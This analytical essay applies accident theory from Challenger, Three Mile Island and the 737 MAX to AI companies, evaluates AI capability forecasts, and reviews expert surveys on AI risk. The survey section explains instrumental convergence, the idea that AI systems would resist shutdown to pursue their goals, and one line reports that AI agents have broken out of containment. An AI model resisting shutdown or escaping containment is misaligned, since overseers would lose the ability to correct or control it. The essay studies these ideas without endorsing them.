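Many people who study corporate crime have assumed that managers break safety rules when they expect to gain more than they lose. Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, calls this the "amoral calculator" model and sets out the evidence for it. The most famous example is a Ford document that estimated that safer fuel systems would cost $137 million and prevent deaths, injuries and burnt cars valued at $49.5 million. The example is weaker than it looks because, as the law professor Gary Schwartz pointed out in 1991,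 Ford wrote the document for a regulator, about a proposed rule for all American cars, not to decide the design of its Pinto. Vaughan also cites Peter Grabosky's study of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two.

Vaughan had expected *Challenger* to be a case of misconduct. More than a year into her research, she examined three of the worst apparent rule violations and found that NASA's rules allowed all of them. After the damage of April 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and a manager then waived it six times in a row. Members of the commission thought he had ignored it, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that recorded an extra review. Vaughan rejects Feynman's comparison of the launches to Russian roulette, because engineers had analysed the damage each time and concluded that it was safe to fly.

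Vaughan's account explains the paperwork well, but it may understate how worried some engineers were. She argues that when the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned of a "catastrophe" in a July 1985 memo, he was using a standard NASA category that applied to more than 700 shuttle parts. But in the same memo, quoted by the Presidential Commission, he also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is not standard terminology. His colleague Robert Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping boosters until it had fixed the rings, but when asked whether he had told anyone, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

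*Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, summarises the official verdict that managers "had known (or should have known)" of the hazard. That wording combines two different accusations, that managers neglected a danger they knew about or that they had a blind spot and missed it.

The difference affects the remedy. Suppose losing a shuttle costs $3 billion. A manager who puts the risk at 1 in 100,000 expects to lose $30,000 per flight, and doubling the penalty for an accident raises that to only $60,000. If he learned that the risk was 1 in 100, his expected loss would rise to $30 million. Even a perfectly selfish manager would respond far more to the correct figure than to a bigger fine.

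### Three Mile Island: warnings that didn't arrive

Vaughan calls it structural secrecy when division of labour and hierarchy keep safety information from people who could act on it. NASA reviewed each launch at four levels. Engineers at the lowest level argued for whole days over thick packets of charts, while the top level got two pages and ten minutes. After a flight in January 1985 damaged several O-rings, an 18-page briefing that raised temperature as an issue was cut to a single page that omitted it. If each of four levels passes on 80% of the concerns it receives, only 41% will get through all four, even if nobody means to hide anything.

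The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* that the officials who approved *Challenger*'s launch did not know about the launch constraint or its six waivers. Organisational structure only partly explains their ignorance. Stanley Reinartz, a manager at the Marshall centre, testified that he told the centre's director about Thiokol's concerns the evening before the launch, but decided not to take them to the next level up, which managed the whole shuttle programme.

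The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is a clearer example. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators assumed that it had closed. Thinking the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted, though nobody died.

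Three Mile Island is a better example of Turner's theory than of Perrow's, although Perrow treated it as his main example of an accident that nobody could have foreseen. He may be right that nobody could list every way such a plant might fail, but somebody had already described this one. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators cut back the cooling, as operators later did at Three Mile Island. Davis-Besse escaped serious damage, partly because its reactor was running at low power. In February 1978 an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, urged the company to warn its customers. His colleagues were still discussing the warning when the Three Mile Island accident happened 13 months later.

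### The Boeing 737 MAX: a regulator that relied on the company

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had been rushing to match a new Airbus, and had modified an old design because that was faster and cheaper than starting again. During development, it gave MCAS more power over the plane while letting it rely on a single sensor.

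The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the safety analysis on its behalf. Such delegation can make a second check almost useless. Suppose Boeing's engineers miss one dangerous flaw in ten, the FAA's engineers also miss one in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then only 1% of flaws escape if both check the plane, but 10% escape if the FAA accepts Boeing's analysis.

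The evidence on the 737 MAX is more damaging to Boeing than *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) suggests. The paper treats the case as one of well-meaning people drifting towards disaster, but in 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud. The FAA also knew the planes were dangerous. After the first crash, its staff estimated that without a fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came about three months after that estimate.

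### Applying the theories to AI

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms found in these accidents are also at work in frontier AI companies.

| Mechanism | What they point to in AI |
|---|---|
| Production pressure | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from past success | Treating test scores and uneventful releases as proof of safety |
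| Structural secrecy | Safety staff who work apart from product teams, some of whom have resigned in public |
| Loss of independent oversight | Companies that write, run and enforce their own safety policies |

Most of this evidence concerns the conditions for drift, such as rivalry and weak regulation, and does not show that standards have slipped. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no decisive evidence and that the same facts could fit companies that are learning. They propose testing the two explanations by tracking how companies revise their safety policies. A company that is learning should change its policy after new safety findings, while one that is drifting should loosen it after a rival's release. Nobody seems to have run this test yet, and it would need care because, if rivals release a major model every month, every revision will come within a month of a release,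 whatever the reason for it.

Past success is weaker evidence of future safety for AI than it was for the shuttle. NASA flew much the same machine each time, so past flights gave it at least a little evidence about the next one. AI companies keep releasing more capable models, and if one model couldn't help anyone make a pathogen, that is almost no evidence that its successor couldn't either.

AI companies also differ from the NASA of 1986 in that many of their staff already know these theories. Barkett and colleagues doubt that this knowledge will protect the companies, and NASA's later history supports their doubt. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after foam from the fuel tank hit a wing. Foam had fallen off on earlier flights, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan largely wrote the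 chapter of the official report that linked the two accidents, so the report does not independently confirm her theory, although the accidents are clearly similar.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw six lessons from past disasters: organisations perceive risks poorly, reward the wrong behaviour, rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and push responsibility onto users and operators. The paper's example of the last is a self-driving Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the car's software had also failed to recognise the victim and people are bad at supervising a machine that nearly always works.

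Another of their examples is a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers had worried about racial bias, but they used past spending to measure how ill people were. Black patients had received less care for the same illnesses, so the program underestimated their needs. These examples show that the lessons can apply to AI, but not how common the failures are, because Kroll and colleagues did not compare companies that followed the lessons with those that ignored them.

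The two papers disagree about which dangers deserve attention. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of AI as a disaster in itself, and think it distracts people from how harm arises in systems already in use. Barkett and colleagues use much of the same research to warn of an AI failure so large that nobody could recover or learn from it. Accident reports can't settle this, because they explain how people overlook a fault, not how bad the worst one could be.

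### Organisations that didn't have a disaster

Researchers who study only disasters can't tell how often drift leads to one. Suppose ten of 1,000 organisations have a disaster, and investigators find that nine of the ten had let their standards slip. They could find this whether few or most of the other 990 had also let their standards slip.

| | Drift is common | Drift is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that drifted | 900 | 100 |
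| Disasters among them | 9 (1%) | 9 (9%) |
| Organisations that did not drift | 100 | 900 |
| Disasters among them | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.1%) |

Drift makes a disaster 81 times as likely if it is rare among organisations, but makes no difference to the risk if it is common. The accident reports would look the same in either case, so finding out which is true would require studying the other 990 organisations.

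Barkett and colleagues reply that they chose their cases for the quality of the records, because organisations that haven't failed rarely let outsiders see theirs. They say the cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. That is a fair defence of the case studies, but they also claim that AI companies are predisposed to drift towards failure, and how often drift ends in failure matters for that claim.

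A 2023 review by Nejc Sedlar and colleagues of 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail found signs of normalised deviance in every industry, so NASA was probably not unusual. But the review covered studies that had applied the concept, and researchers are less likely to write such a study about a workplace where they found no deviance. If drift is present everywhere, it is also less useful for predicting which organisation will have an accident.

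Feynman provided some better evidence by examining parts of the shuttle that had not failed. He found the same slipping standards in the main engines, where NASA had stopped counting a cracked turbine blade as a failure and counted only a broken one. The software team, by contrast, investigated the cause of every error it found, and a separate group tested each program as a suspicious customer would. Both teams worked for the same agency under the same schedule, so production pressure doesn't always lead to drift, and independent testing may help to prevent it.

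Experiments avoid the problem of selecting disasters. In 2008 Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of a fictional spacecraft project who had made several doubtful decisions. They rated him almost as highly when the mission succeeded only by luck as when it went smoothly, and lower when it failed. People may therefore take a near miss as a sign of success, much as NASA did with its O-rings.

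#### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s, Karlene Roberts and other researchers in California studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers, where even a junior sailor can stop a landing. They called these high-reliability organisations. According to Kroll and colleagues' summary of the research, such organisations treat small irregularities as problems to solve, value maintenance as well as innovation, and investigate failures without looking for someone to blame.

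These findings count against Perrow's view that accidents in complex systems are inevitable. But the researchers made the same mistake in reverse by choosing organisations with good records, which may be due to luck. NASA might have qualified in 1985, the year before the Challenger disaster, because it had flown more than 20 shuttle flights without a death.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying American nuclear weapons, which had never detonated by accident. He found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off an alarm. Faulty wiring at a Wisconsin airfield turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

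AI companies may also find high reliability harder to achieve than a navy does, because they are competing to release products first. Kroll and colleagues describe a method from a more commercial setting, used by engineers who keep large websites running. A company decides in advance how much downtime it will tolerate, for example 0.1%, or about 43 minutes a month. Once a service has used up its allowance, the engineers can hold back new features until it is stable again. Managers can still overrule them, but the process deliberately makes this difficult. The method works because outages are frequent enough to count and small enough to survive, so an AI company couldn't use it directly for catastrophic risk. It could still decide, before testing a model, which results would stop the release.

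### Investigations and near-miss reports in aviation

Aviation has the longest experience with remedies for structural secrecy. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning on to TWA's.

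The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to close this gap. Pilots and controllers report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. The system has received more than two million reports. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of both the FAA and the industry, investigates accidents and publishes its findings.

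American airlines became much safer in this period. The FAA estimates that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. From February 2009 until January 2025, no American airliner had a crash that killed more than one person. It is hard to say how much of this came from reporting and investigation, since planes also gained better engines and devices that warn pilots of mountains and other aircraft. Voluntary reports can't measure how often a mistake happens, because nobody knows how many go unreported.

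Barkett and colleagues recommend versions of both bodies for AI, with investigators who don't depend on the companies for money or access. The *Challenger* case suggests a limit to what near-miss reports can do, because NASA had measured the O-ring damage to a thousandth of an inch and then classified it as acceptable.

Aviation has failed in the same way. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Using data that the FAA already had, the National Transportation Safety Board found that helicopters and airliners had come dangerously close near the airport 85 times in just over three years before the accident.

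## Forecasts of AI progress checked against what happened

Accident investigators know the outcome, so hindsight can influence what they find. Written forecasts avoid this problem because nobody can change the number afterwards. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complains that people easily revise unwritten forecasts. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment or solved famous mathematical problems. Both have now happened, and people keep naming further feats that would change their minds.

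Most scored forecasts about AI concern what it will be able to do. Only a few concern the harm it might cause.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that an AI model will pass a certain exam this year. If it passes, she scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and if it fails, she scores 0.8² = 0.64. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

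Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score. If she believes an event has an 80% chance and says so, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she says 95% to sound decisive, it worsens to 0.18. A single question reveals little about her skill, since an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five.

### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts. The others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics or related subjects. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then debated them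 in mixed teams. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this, so carelessness probably doesn't explain their mistakes.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of those were about AI. Three covered its scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and the fourth was whether it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

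| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these had all been yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' figures would have an average Brier score of 0.82 and the experts' 0.58. Answering 50% every time would have scored far better than either group.

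The four misses may be little more informative than a single miss, however. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But the same improvements in language models produced all four. A forecaster who saw a 2% chance of very fast progress could have missed all four and still have been reasonable.

The experts' more accurate forecasts on AI may also reflect optimism about technology in general. Both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted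 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so their success doesn't show that a formula would have predicted the olympiad medal.

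### Todd's review of forecasts since 2025

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events up to October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

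Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he joined an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. He predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had already solved 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel.

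Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI began improving faster in 2024, and he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends because he didn't know whether that would last. He also treated progress as a straight line, though a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. The second mistake is a form of exponential growth bias, and he made it even though he writes about AI progress for a living.

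Forecasts of revenue were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of unusually rapid progress, projected revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

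Todd chose which forecasts to review, and he covered a period in which AI progress sped up. A similar review of 18 slow months would probably have favoured sceptics over optimists.

#### The 2054 estimate

The largest forecasting error in Todd's review concerns mathematics. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

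The researchers' estimated date had not been getting closer as the models improved. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that it was 27 years away in AI Impacts' previous survey, in 2023. That would be about 2050, so the estimate became about four years later in little more than a year, though different people may have answered the two surveys.

A median date is hard to score because it means only that the event is as likely to happen before that date as after it. If the researchers had spread a 50% chance evenly over the 30 years to 2054, they would have given a solution by September 2026 about a 3% chance. The institute's expert panel looks much better on a similar question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem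 by 2040. That was an easier target, and an early success is consistent with the forecast.

### How the expert panel moved in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI model would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant five. A reader pointed out that earlier models had together solved three of the 15.

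In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the panel's first survey about how important AI will be by 2040. On its scale, credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the average expert's rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's rating hardly changed, rising from 7.18 to 7.25.

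Superforecasters, whose predictions about AI in the 2022 tournament had been less accurate than the experts', now expected artificial general intelligence slightly sooner than the experts did, in 2047 rather than 2050. The survey defined it as AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all desk work. Both dates are conditional on it arriving before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely.

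One question shows in more detail how the panel went wrong. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete 1.5-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

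METR had first found that horizons doubled every seven months, and later that they were doubling about every four. A little over eight months remained in the year.

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 hours |
| 4 months | 6.4 hours |

The experts' median matches the older trend exactly, so they may have understood exponential growth well enough but used an out-of-date rate. Todd had predicted six hours, close to what the newer trend implies, and in October he thought his forecast was on track.

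People who already expected very fast progress have been surprised too. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The most bullish of them had previously given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. Other forecasters will find it hard to check the basis for this change because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

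### Forecasts that were close, and some that came too soon

Some forecasters did not underestimate AI progress. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey about the coming year, and the research group Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
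| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark score forecasts were mostly accurate, though one was too high. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. Tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have produced only $19.2 billion.

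The respondents were unusual in that most followed AI closely, half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would go extremely badly. They also forecast only one year ahead, too short a time for misjudging exponential growth to have much effect. Their success suggests that attentive people can predict AI progress a year ahead, but regulators often need to plan five years ahead.

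Older surveys give a less consistent picture than Todd or Epoch AI. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. After ChatGPT arrived, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their answers "just right" overall. The AI blog Planned Obsolescence concluded from several measures that language models had surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023.

People have also long predicted AI advances too early, and the website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists many examples. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within eight years. The archive lists only predictions that failed or are still open, so it can't show how often optimists are wrong.

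AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a small website that grades prominent predictions about AI, had settled five by September 2026. It marked only one as correct, the prediction that AI would win an olympiad gold medal. The four misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This sample is skewed toward bold predictions, because cautious ones rarely become prominent.

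Todd found that company leaders' timing was more accurate than this record suggests. If they said something would take six months, it usually took between six and 18. Executives have a motive to exaggerate, because optimism attracts investors, but they also see new models months before anyone else. Their forecasting record counts somewhat against the idea that the people who build AI can't see how fast it is improving.

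### The dispute over exponential growth

Nobody can tell from early data alone whether a quantity will keep doubling or level off. An S-shaped curve with ceiling γ has the formula h = γeˣ/(1 + eˣ), where x increases steadily with time. While h is far below the ceiling, this curve is almost the same as the exponential γeˣ, differing by only 5% when h is about 5% of the ceiling. The two separate clearly only near the inflection point, where growth stops accelerating and h is half the ceiling.

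Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that AI progress had already passed its inflection point, after which growth slows. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and the curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. If that curve was right, time horizons could never be more than double their level on that date.

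Ge and colleagues also built a second model that multiplied two S-shaped curves, one for basic language ability and one for the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI introduced in 2024. In this model, a new technique can keep overall growth looking exponential after an older one has levelled off. Without another breakthrough, the model predicted a plateau soon after mid-2026. They presented this as a plausible alternative to METR's trend, which they did not rule out.

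Their simple curve fitted the data much better than METR's, but they acknowledged that the comparison was not quite fair. They measured errors in the horizons themselves, which gives great weight to the few latest models. METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, which treats a 10% error the same way whether the task takes a minute or a day.

The data since then are evidence against the plateau. The second model and METR's trend began to diverge around July 2026. In November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Progress was weaker on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

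Critics have also questioned what the time horizons mean. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking humans two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may have made earlier progress look more impressive than it was, but the leading models of 2026 are well past that range. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human completion times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

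Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those measured inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If both horizons doubled every four months, a factor of 33 would put real work about 20 months behind the benchmarks. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than that, so the delay may be increasing. Forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores may have been more accurate about everyday work.

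### Whether misjudging capability means misjudging danger

The chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI depends on how likely such AI is to arrive and how dangerous it would be if it did. Suppose an official sees a 20% chance that AI able to do scientific research on its own arrives by 2035, and a 5% chance that it then causes a catastrophe, for an overall estimate of 1%. If she learns that the first figure should be 80%, her estimate rises to 4%. A colleague who revises the first figure in the same way but puts the second at 0.01% would go from 0.002% to 0.008%. Both estimates quadruple, but hers is still 500 times his.

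Consistent with this, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. Neither people who are worried about those risks nor people who aren't can claim that the better forecasters agree with them. But the test was weak. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, which makes a link between accuracy and beliefs hard to detect.

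In a separate study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts, saw a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Both groups looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

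Three questions in Epoch AI's comparison are more directly about danger than the rest. Respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' risks during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time.

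The forecasting error about biological and chemical threats is the most relevant to blind spots. Many respondents doubted that a model could give meaningful help to someone with only basic training, but Epoch AI judged that a later model could. Epoch AI also cites an earlier study in which superforecasters and biology experts greatly underestimated such help. These people had considered the danger and thought it unlikely, so they misjudged it but did not have a blind spot as defined here.

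Underestimating capability can also cause harm by leaving too little time. A regulator who expects a dangerous ability in 2030 may schedule the rules for 2029. If the ability arrives in 2027, the rules will come two years late, even if she judged the danger correctly.

### Whether training and pooling reduce error

Superforecasters first emerged from a four-year contest that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes how the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won it by finding the most accurate 2% of their volunteers and putting them in teams. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of instruction in probability also improved volunteers' Brier scores by 6% to 11%. An improvement of that size would have made little difference to the AI forecasts of 2022, since reducing the superforecasters' average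 score of 0.82 by 10% gives 0.74, which is still much worse than answering 50% every time.

The contest's questions were also easier to define than most questions about AI risk. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that real problems are messier than tournament questions. Someone can score a forecast of an olympiad medal within a day, but people may never agree on whether humans have lost control of an AI system.

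The evidence for pooling forecasts is stronger. Suppose two forecasters give 90% and 50% to an event that happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13, while their average forecast of 70% gets a better score of 0.09. An averaged forecast's Brier score is never worse than the average of the individual scores, and the improvement is larger when the forecasters disagree more. In the tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual by about one standard deviation. However, the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that the pooled forecasts were more accurate than extending the current trend.

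Pooling forecasts can't correct an error that every forecaster shares. If every member of a panel assumes that time horizons double every seven months, their average forecast will reflect that assumption. A panel could guard against this by calculating what the latest trend implies before anyone makes a forecast, and asking members whose forecasts differ from it to explain why.

Forecasters could also admit more uncertainty. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. One question was how well the best AI system would do in a programming contest by 2027. The readers' ranges for this question were so narrow and far apart that no result could fall inside more than half of them.

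## Surveys of AI researchers, executives and officials

Survey researchers can ask people whether they had thought about a subject before, which arguments about AI's dangers they know, and which dangers worry them most. A scored forecast measures only how well someone judged a question. However, most people ignore survey invitations, and those who reply may differ from the rest.

### Whether unworried experts know the arguments

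Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined why some AI experts fear a catastrophe and others dismiss the idea. Field invited 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

The experts were asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence. This is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. A system told to cure a disease and a system told to make money might both resist being shut down, because neither can succeed once it is off. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that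 is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

The experts also rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
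| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

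The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was exaggerated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop self-preservation drives and wanted more caution. The 77% who thought researchers should be concerned were not all in the second cluster. Since 42% of respondents thought AGI was too far away to worry about, at least 19% (77 + 42 − 100) held both views if the same people answered both questions.

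Field found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety, and inferred that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, many AI researchers have a blind spot, since the literature is free to read. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion.

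The safety researchers alone could produce a correlation of that size. In a hypothetical sample of 100 respondents, nine are safety researchers and 21 know the term, including all nine. The safety researchers rate the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated at 1.57, as Field's did, and everyone else rates it at 3.3 whether or not they know the term. The 21 who know it average about 2.6, compared with 3.3 for the rest. Given how widely Field's respondents varied, that difference gives a correlation of about −0.25, even though learning the term changed nobody's mind in this example. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey.

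People who already worry about AI may read more about its dangers, so concern could cause familiarity. Experts can also know an idea without knowing its name. Half of them expected self-preservation drives to emerge, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts, though most barely knew the term. The most worried experts also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could use Field's reasoning to conclude that worry comes from not understanding how AI works.

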